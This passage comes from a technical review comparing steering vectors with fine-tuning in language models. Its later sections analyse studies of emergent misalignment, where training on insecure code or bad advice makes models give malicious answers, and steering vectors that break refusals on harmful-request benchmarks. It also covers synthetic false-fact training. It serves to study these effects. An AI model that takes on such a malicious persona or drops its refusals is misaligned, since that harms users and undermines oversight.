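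The relevant direction also seems to depend on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy vector with examples already in the prompt. With just one example, its direction clearly differed from the original vector's, and the new vectors had a weaker effect at equal length. A fixed vector can therefore add a steady amount to the log-odds even as the activations that distinguish the two answers change.

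More fundamentally, the formula describes only one number, the probability of a yes or a no. If two interventions both raise this number smoothly, more of one can make up for less of the other. In the invented example, 36 examples without steering and 16 with steering both give a probability of 50%, but the two models might write quite different essays or react differently to a request for help. The examples also show the model a format and specific opinions, which the vector may not convey. The experiments show that the two interventions match on averaged answers to the task, but they don't test whether the interventions generalise alike or cause the same internal computation.

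They also don't include a fine-tuned model. One could fit the formula to a model before and after fine-tuning on the same persona. If only b changed, fine-tuning would act like a constant amount of steering on this measure. But γ could change too, since Malu and colleagues' translation models became worse at using examples after some kinds of fine-tuning. If γ did change, a fixed vector that matched the fine-tuned model with no examples in the prompt would stop matching it as examples were added.

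## When has fine-tuning learned little more than an added vector?

A fixed vector can replace a weight update if fine-tuning shifts the activations by nearly the same amount on every input. This seems to happen not only after very simple training, such as training a model to be polite, but also in some cases where the model appears to have worked something out from its training data.

### Naming an unnamed city

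Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and places with made-up names. One example gives the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example identifies City 50337, and all the real cities are at least 2,000 km from it. Asked afterwards which country City 50337 is in, the model correctly answered France, and it gave that answer more often than it did for the other made-up names. In out-of-context reasoning like this, the model combines information from many training examples to answer a different kind of question, with none of those examples in its prompt.

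Putting the examples in the prompt was no substitute. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities when it had to answer at once, without reasoning in writing, and it did little better with 200 examples than with 10. (Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks that suit fine-tuning, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests.)

A steering vector is more promising because the base model already encodes where Paris is and what people eat there. Training may only have to make the later layers process "City 50337" as they would "Paris", and one added vector could do that.

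### What the LoRA update adds

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one task, the model learns distances to one city, which is given a codename. In another, it learns the inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, under a random name, and then has to describe the function. In a third, it learns to always take the risky option or always take the safe one, and then has to say which kind of model it is.

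They fine-tuned the MLPs with rank-64 LoRA, either in all layers or only in the down-projection W₂ of one layer. On the risk task, LoRA in the best single layer did as well as LoRA in all layers. On the functions and cities tasks, LoRA in all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because it overfitted, but LoRA in one well-chosen layer did produce it (layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 and layer 15 for Tokyo). The findings that follow therefore concern LoRA in a single layer where it generalised well.

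Wang, Engels and colleagues then compared the vectors that this update adds to the layer's output for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the rank-64 update, which can write along up to 64 independent directions, used essentially one on these texts.

This alone doesn't make it a steering vector, because the amount added could still vary from token to token, as with any rank-1 update, and taking the absolute value hides differences in sign.

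A better test is to extract the direction and add a fixed amount of it to the base model. Wang, Engels and colleagues set this amount to the average that the LoRA update had added along that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors produced out-of-context reasoning when added in early layers, but they generalised less well than the LoRA update and their results varied more. So the direction accounts for much of the update's effect, but fixing the amount loses some of it.

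### Training a vector from scratch

Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly on the same data. These did as well as LoRA or better on the out-of-context questions about risk, functions and cities. (The account works less well for behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes.)

However, on the risk task they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and on the other two tasks only at the codename's tokens. The experimenter therefore chooses where the change applies, which fine-tuning would have to learn. This is a small advantage when the model learns one city, but Treutlein's models learned five at once, and nothing in the base model connects one arbitrary number with Paris and another with Lagos. Replacing that training would probably require five vectors and a rule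 for choosing between them.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the experiment to models that had learned to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. They then asked the models about their own behaviour. The figures are the percentage of answers that showed awareness of it:

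| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

Again, the trained vectors match the single-layer update and the extracted ones score slightly lower. But many of the questions ask for a single word, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and switching a model from one word to another is one of the easiest changes a vector can make. We can't tell from these scores whether the steered model would also write the same code as the fine-tuned one.

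### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept, and that both LoRA and vector training find this representation. If so, one might expect to be able to predict the vector before training. For a codename that stands for London, it would be the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename.

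This obvious vector works in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. On the function task, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors trained with different random seeds also weren't much alike.

One explanation is that the later layers ignore many directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the behaviour depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have exactly the same effect, although they point in almost opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.92). More generally, adding a small vector v changes the model's output scores by about

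J(x)v

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation on input x. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that v and v + n have the same first-order effect whenever J(x)n = 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there may be many directions n for which this is at least nearly true.

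Training also does little to remove a component that has no effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues started each vector in a random direction and trained it without weight decay, which would have shrunk the unused parts. Some of the difference between seeds may therefore be left over from the random starting vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, such as formality, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores changed by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. This is weak evidence if the steering vector was much longer than 1, since adding the random vector would have changed it very little. They also report two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 and nearly the same effect,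 but two vectors that both did almost nothing would also have nearly the same effect.

The mathematical point holds without these experiments. Because J(x) depends on the input, two vectors can have the same effect on every prompt in a test but different effects on other prompts. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have different effects on any prompt that made the later layers use the second coordinate.

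Even vectors for the same task can have low similarity, so comparing directions is a poor way to tell whether two vectors do the same thing. Bozoukov and colleagues found that their vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that the model represents the two kinds of self-awareness separately. Their transfer test is more convincing evidence, because vectors from one task produced the right kind of answer on the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

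### Steering a base model to reason

Solving a maths problem can take hundreds of words. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one steering vector per layer with reinforcement learning. They compared this with full reinforcement learning on four models and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

When the training and test problems came from the same set, the vectors closed 80% to 116% of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. A figure above 100% means the vectors did better than full training. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% as a base model, 73.8% with vectors, 76.5% with LoRA and 78.9% with full training.

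The starting point of 0.6% may be so low because the model got a reward only if it put the correct answer in a special box, which a base model may not do. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.9% on GSM8K for the same base model, with a different prompt and a language model as the grader. So most of the improvement may have come from presenting answers properly. If the starting point is 51.9%, the vectors' shortfall of 5 points is almost a fifth of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models.

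A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used six harder maths tests. These were the average scores, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Best single-layer vector | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector per layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
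| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The last three rows also use random sampling. The vectors come within a point of full training on both models. But for Llama, always picking the most probable token closes two thirds of the gap without any training. Much of the gain from full training and steering on this model may therefore come from making its choices less random.

A vector added after the last layer can only make some words more likely and others less likely. In Qwen, such a vector closed about half of the gap between the base model and the model fully trained with reinforcement learning. It mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, the base model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

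Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones. Neither did as well as the original, so a different vector can't always match it.

The effect of adding a fixed vector at one layer varies across tokens in later layers. One layer later, each token's shift still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. In subsequent layers, the similarity could fall much lower, though it stayed above 0.3. A researcher who measured the shift several layers too late could therefore mistake the effect of a single constant vector for a more complicated change from fine-tuning.

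### Choosing when to steer

Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models with a more elaborate kind of steering. They sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a vector for each category. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model, and a small network set the vector's strength.

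For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed an average of 76% of the gap between base model and reasoning model on three maths tests, while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, because the four models trained only by imitation average about 8%, with essentially no gain for the two smallest.

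Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. This fits Nguyen's measurements, in which linearisation failed for supervised fine-tuning but worked well for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method of finding vectors may just work less well for imitation-trained models.

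Both the choice of vector and the positions where it was added mattered. In the two models examined more closely, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on average over two tests, but picking the category at random closed only 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions closed 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

A constant vector seems able to produce reasoning even without a way to select when it acts, since Sinii's vectors were constant and did about as well. The best vector applied at a single layer closed 80% of the gap on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, measured from the base model's score when it always picks the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors on the reward itself, so the base model's later layers could determine what a constant shift would do at each token. Venhoff's method needs a selector because each of its vectors produces one specific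 kind of step. Its results are therefore evidence about which skills the base model has, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning installs a selector.

### Rank-one updates

Between a constant vector and a full update lies the rank-1 update, which adds (wᵀh)u. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 LoRA on 1,000 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1, adapting every attention and MLP matrix of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model and closed 73% to 90% of the gap to full fine-tuning:

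| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the lowest figure comes from 8 additional correct answers where full fine-tuning gave 11.

Ward and colleagues found that wᵀh rose on recognisable things, such as the word "Wait" or the variables in an equation. But steering with the extracted directions gave inconclusive results. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much effect, and the model then tended to keep backtracking.

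The different outcomes may be due to w, which a steering vector omits. A direction that is useful after "Wait" could be useless or harmful at other tokens. The update also has 448 components that work together, so any one of them may do little by itself. The failed steering doesn't settle which explanation is right, and Ward and colleagues don't claim it does. Their experiment shows that even a tiny update can be a poor candidate for replacement by steering vectors.

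The same distinction matters for a related finding about reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits each matrix's weight change into rank-1 parts, keeps only the largest and scales it up to the size of the whole change. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same procedure and cites an earlier finding that such models reason about as well as fully trained ones. The scaling could matter, since it doubles a part that contains a quarter of the squared change. What each rank-1 part adds to the matrix's output also still depends on the input.

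*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) often comes close to the performance of full fine-tuning with updates smaller than a kilobyte, but reports that this works only for reinforcement learning on large models. Few parameters are enough there, presumably because the model already has most of the skill. However, even a few parameters can produce a change that varies greatly from token to token.

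### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most of these studies looked for a constant shift on text related to the training, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for one on unrelated text. They ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their base models on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in activations between the two at each of the first five tokens. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about how to bake a cake.

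An AI agent that could see what these averages encoded and ask the models up to five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

However, a readable average doesn't mean that the displacement is nearly constant, since the average could still account for a small share of the change. Minder and colleagues steered by adding these averages to the fine-tuned model, not the base model, so they didn't test whether the vector can replace the training.

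To test whether the constant part matters, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average displacement with the base model's value. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary web text. They infer that the constant part is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by always predicting text about baking, even in unrelated contexts.

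### What makes the change nearly constant

A short calculation shows why shared content has this effect. If we add the same vector v to the activation on every example, the gradient of the total loss with respect to v is

Σᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the gradient for example i, as in COLD-Steer. If 100 examples all pull in the same direction with strength 1, the sum has length 100. If they pull in unrelated directions, it typically has length 10. Training therefore pushes hard towards a constant shift when every example benefits from the same one, as with documents on one topic or choices that are always risky.

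Training on data where the shift would do harm has the opposite effect. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With two web texts per document, steering with the average displacement had almost no effect on what the models wrote about, though some tokens related to the training topic remained readable in one Qwen model.

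The size of the first drop is informative. Suppose a constant shift of size s costs (s − 1)² on each training document and s² on each web text. With r web texts per document, the best shift is

s = 1/(1 + r)

which for r = 0.1 is still 0.91. If the model could learn only a constant, a little web text should hardly have mattered. But a weight update can also learn to shift the activations on text about baking and leave other text alone, which costs nothing on either. Even a small amount of unrelated data gives it a reason to do that. The trace would then disappear from random web text, while the model might still shift its activations on text about baking.

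Mixing in web text also separates the topic from the facts. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the traces faded much more than the false beliefs did, so the models must have stored much of what they learned outside the constant part. A vector can make a model talk about cakes, but the belief that they should bake at 450 degrees has to show up only when someone asks about the temperature. In the Llama model, the traces vanished with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

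An added vector is also more likely to match fine-tuning if the base model already has the concept or skill, because the vector then only has to activate it. That would explain why vectors are better at replacing reinforcement learning than imitation of a stronger model. Broad training is harder to replace with a constant shift, even when the skills are familiar. Chat training covers so many topics and kinds of request that few shifts help on all of them, and Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of chat training.

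## Do steering and prompting reproduce emergent misalignment?

A steering vector could plausibly reproduce emergent misalignment, because the fine-tuning examples are all bad in a similar way and the model has already learned from pretraining how a malicious character talks. But the resulting behaviour is broad, so a substitute has to match the fine-tuned model on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

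Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), most of GPT-4o's misalignment disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course. This contrast may not hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after training on the educational version.

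Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by sampling a model's free-form answers to open-ended questions and having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

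Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with a stricter grader. They also produced it by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries much less information than an example to imitate. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

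*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal, in which fine-tuning makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model might refuse to help with a crime but still suggest one to someone who only says they are bored.

### The evidence for a shared direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction induced misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

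Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised steering vectors on single examples, without using a fine-tuned model. Vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions, so a vector can generalise from code to broader harm much as fine-tuning does.

Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as "evil", where the vector v is the mean activation under an evil system prompt minus the mean under a kind one. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors. They also predicted a dataset's effect before training by projecting its answers onto v and comparing them with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along v, training should strengthen the trait. This method gives one number per dataset, so it can't predict which questions the model will answer badly.

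Nadaf's experiments suggest some caution about such forecasts. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers on individual prompts, and compared this with the change after up to 375 steps. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, but it was similar for insecure and educational code. The correlation mostly reflected how easily any training moved the preference on each prompt, and much less what was bad about the data.

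The directions seem to exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that these vectors still steered the finished chat model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few directions from a learned dictionary of 2.1 million, to find directions that became more active after training on bad advice. Adding one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

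Nadaf compared a steered model with a fine-tuned one more directly. The experiment ran a Qwen model on the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description of the speaker changed, so it caused the differences in activations. Nadaf did this in four domains and extracted a small subspace from the differences.

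Adding the subspace to the original model at increasing strengths produced misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The fine-tuned model's rate was 27.7%, so some strength between the last two would match it on average. But the fine-tuned model's rate ranged from zero on some questions to almost half on others, so a matching average wouldn't show that the steered model fails on the same questions.

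The subspace is enough to make the original model misaligned, but removing it from the fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may come through other routes, or removal at this stage may just be a weak intervention, and Nadaf's experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Removing the subspace throughout training prevented misalignment altogether, but it also prevented the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

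In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the base model towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance.

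Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs reduced misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it is some evidence that different fine-tuning runs change the model internally in similar ways.

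A steering vector would not necessarily match the fine-tuned models in the same way. The three shared heads are in layers 18 and 21, and the direction Haseeb and Tahir traced is in layer 23. Adding that direction to the base model at layer 23 would bypass the heads that produce it in the fine-tuned models, even if the answers were the same.

### Adding the average displacement to the base model

Cao and colleagues took their vectors from the fine-tuned model, using its average displacements on the coding requests. They multiplied the vectors by three and added them at layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. They did this at every prompt token and for the next three generation steps, then let the model continue without the vectors.

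They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300). The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a harmful and coherent answer:

| Model | StrongREJECT: base | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: base | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
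| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every case. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify the danger of the original training. The same results are weaker evidence that steering can replace fine-tuning. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning slightly reduced the number of harmful answers from Llama, from 7 to 2, while steering with the vector derived from that training raised it to 64.

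The results also differ by category. With Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model about disinformation, illegal goods and non-violent crime, equally often about sexual content, and slightly less often about violence and hate. On HEx-PHI, it gave them more often in five of ten categories, including malware and financial advice. The pattern changed with the model. For questions about political campaigning, steering produced harmful answers more often than fine-tuning did in the 27-billion-parameter model, but less often in the two smaller models of the same family.

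The steered answers also differed in form from those of the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models often put unneeded code into harmful answers, a habit left over from their training data. A judge scored this from 0 to 100, and for Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the average was 40 after fine-tuning and 11 with steering. Cao and colleagues regard the steered answers as more dangerous because they are easier to use. But steering copied the effects of fine-tuning imperfectly, since the vector reproduced the harmful content and lost much of the coding habit.

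Cao and colleagues give two examples of requests that the fine-tuned model refused and the steered model answered, one about harassing people online and one about falsely accusing a business. They chose these examples, so we can't tell how common such disagreements are. The models also sampled their StrongREJECT answers at random, so the same model could refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Comparing two samples from the fine-tuned model, or two fine-tuning runs, would give a baseline rate of disagreement.

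Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, as a control, also weakened its refusals. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT prompts and 15.0% of HEx-PHI prompts, about half the rates after training on insecure code. But adding the vector from the secure-code model at the same layers and strength produced no harmful answers. Steering with a fixed vector therefore missed the effect of training on secure code, though it exaggerated the effect of training on insecure code.

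Cao and colleagues take this control as evidence that the insecure-code vector is special. However, they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have been shorter. They cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal, but unlike Nadaf, they didn't test random vectors of the same length.

Both benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, and a model can become more compliant without becoming emergently misaligned. The results show that vectors from a narrow task can break refusals in many areas, but the benchmarks don't test whether the steered model would volunteer malicious advice in reply to an innocent question, which was the surprising part of the original finding. Wang and colleagues and Nadaf used open-ended questions, so their evidence is better on this point.

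### What happens at the original strength?

If the average displacement were a faithful substitute, it should work at a strength of one. Cao and colleagues varied the strength in Qwen3.5-27B on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts:

| Strength | Harmful and coherent answers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

At a steering strength of one, every answer was coherent and only one was harmful, compared with 62 from the fine-tuned model. The last row shows no harmful answers because a strength of five broke the model, leaving only four coherent answers.

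This experiment added vectors at layers 0 to 15, whereas the main experiment used layers 22 to 25. Cao and colleagues don't report a strength of one at the later layers, so the comparison isn't exact. But the nominal strength also understates how much they added. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by layer 25 the main experiment has added

3(v₂₂ + v₂₃ + v₂₄ + v₂₅)

where vₗ is the average displacement after layer ℓ. The fine-tuned model's average displacement at that point is just v₂₅. If the four vectors are similar, the steered model receives about twelve times the displacement, apart from whatever the layers in between do in response.

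The same applies to the weaker test. If the displacement grows steadily from u after layer 0 to 16u after layer 15, adding all sixteen vectors at a strength of one adds 136u, or 8.5 times the final displacement. The test still produced only one harmful answer. Most of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers therefore probably come from something the average leaves out. This could be the variation between prompts, the displacement on the answer's own tokens (which Cao and colleagues excluded from the average), or changes in how later layers respond.

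The choice of layers matters as much as the strength. At a strength of three, steering layers 22 to 25 produced 105 harmful answers, steering layers 21 to 24 produced 45, and steering only layers 24 and 25 produced 1. Choosing different layers could therefore make steering look much weaker or much stronger than fine-tuning. The main experiment steered layers 22 to 25 at the same strength on the same prompts but found 73 harmful answers. Some setting may have differed between the two runs, but the difference of 32 answers between them is larger than the difference of 11 between the steered model's 73 and the fine-tuned model's 62.

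### Which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly

Li and colleagues asked where misalignment appears after fine-tuning. They trained six kinds of model on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, in 12 combinations. For testing, they took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They measured how far each prompt x was from the training data inside the base model, before any fine-tuning:

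distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a layer near the middle of the model, and c is the average of that activation over the training prompts. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

The fine-tuned models' answers were more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The correlation was only −0.07 for the base models' answers, so fine-tuning must have created the pattern.

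The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins' average scores with distance. Averaging 20 prompts removes most of the variation unrelated to distance. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across bins. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern held across many layers.

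Open-endedness is another possible explanation for the three advice datasets, because open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data and also leave more room for an evil answer. Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

Other studies also find that the damage is uneven and partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used the activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards, and the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong career advice failed most often on questions about safety and harm, which are closest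 to the training data. It also gave misaligned answers to questions about its worldview and everyday relationships.

The neural tangent kernel gives one reason why distance from the training data should matter. In a layer that computes Wh + b, a gradient step on W changes the output for a new input h in proportion to hᵢ·h, its inner product with the training input hᵢ. If all the inputs have length 1, and two new prompts have inner products of 0.9 and 0.3 with the training example, the step changes the first prompt's output three times as much as the second's. A steering vector changes both outputs equally, so any difference in its effect on the two prompts must come from later layers.

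This can't be the full explanation. In the Gemma model trained on insecure code, the cosine similarities between test prompts and the training average were all between 0.95 and 0.99, so the factor hᵢ·h would hardly vary with direction, but the distance pattern still appeared. Training for many steps through many layers evidently makes the model more selective than one step through one layer would.

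### Directions that don't transfer

Li and colleagues also tested how general the shared misalignment direction is. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo's results suggest. But the medical direction had a similarity of −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

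Vectors with low similarity can still have the same effect, so a better test is to intervene with them. In the OLMo model trained on medical advice, Li and colleagues found that removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.3%. The test covered only one pair of datasets at one layer and did not include a random direction as a control, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single direction that works for every kind of emergent misalignment.

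The disagreement with Soligo comes partly from the choice of data. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, and they lie close together in the base model's activation space. Haseeb and Tahir used the same three datasets, so the shared heads they found may also be specific to bad advice. A vector extracted from a model trained on one of these datasets might be a reasonable substitute for training on another, but a poor substitute for training on insecure code.

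### Asking a model to be evil

If fine-tuning on bad data simply gave a model an evil persona, an instruction to be evil should have much the same effect. Li and colleagues compared the two on 2,000 unfiltered user prompts, using four models and their versions fine-tuned on insecure code. They also put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt, in reply to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. The table gives the average evilness score and the correlation between distance and evilness:

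| Method | Average evilness | Average correlation | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Fine-tuning, steering and prompting all made the models more evil, but only fine-tuning consistently had a stronger effect on prompts near the training data than on prompts far from it. Putting evil examples in the prompt often had a stronger effect on the far prompts.

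This difference would matter even if the average scores were equal. Suppose a fine-tuned model has an evilness score of 50 on prompts near its training data and 10 on distant ones, while a prompted model scores 30 on both. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models average 30. Someone who used the prompted model to find out where the fine-tuned one is dangerous would wrongly conclude that it is equally dangerous on both kinds. The two models have a task match on the mixed test but not a generalisation match.

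Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a persona elicited by a prompt, but their results vary by model. Although the correlation under the evil system prompt averaged −0.08, it was −0.66 in OLMo, practically the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. OLMo was the only one of the four models in which the evil prompt matched fine-tuning on this measure. The methods also differed in strength, so a comparison at equal average evilness would be fairer.

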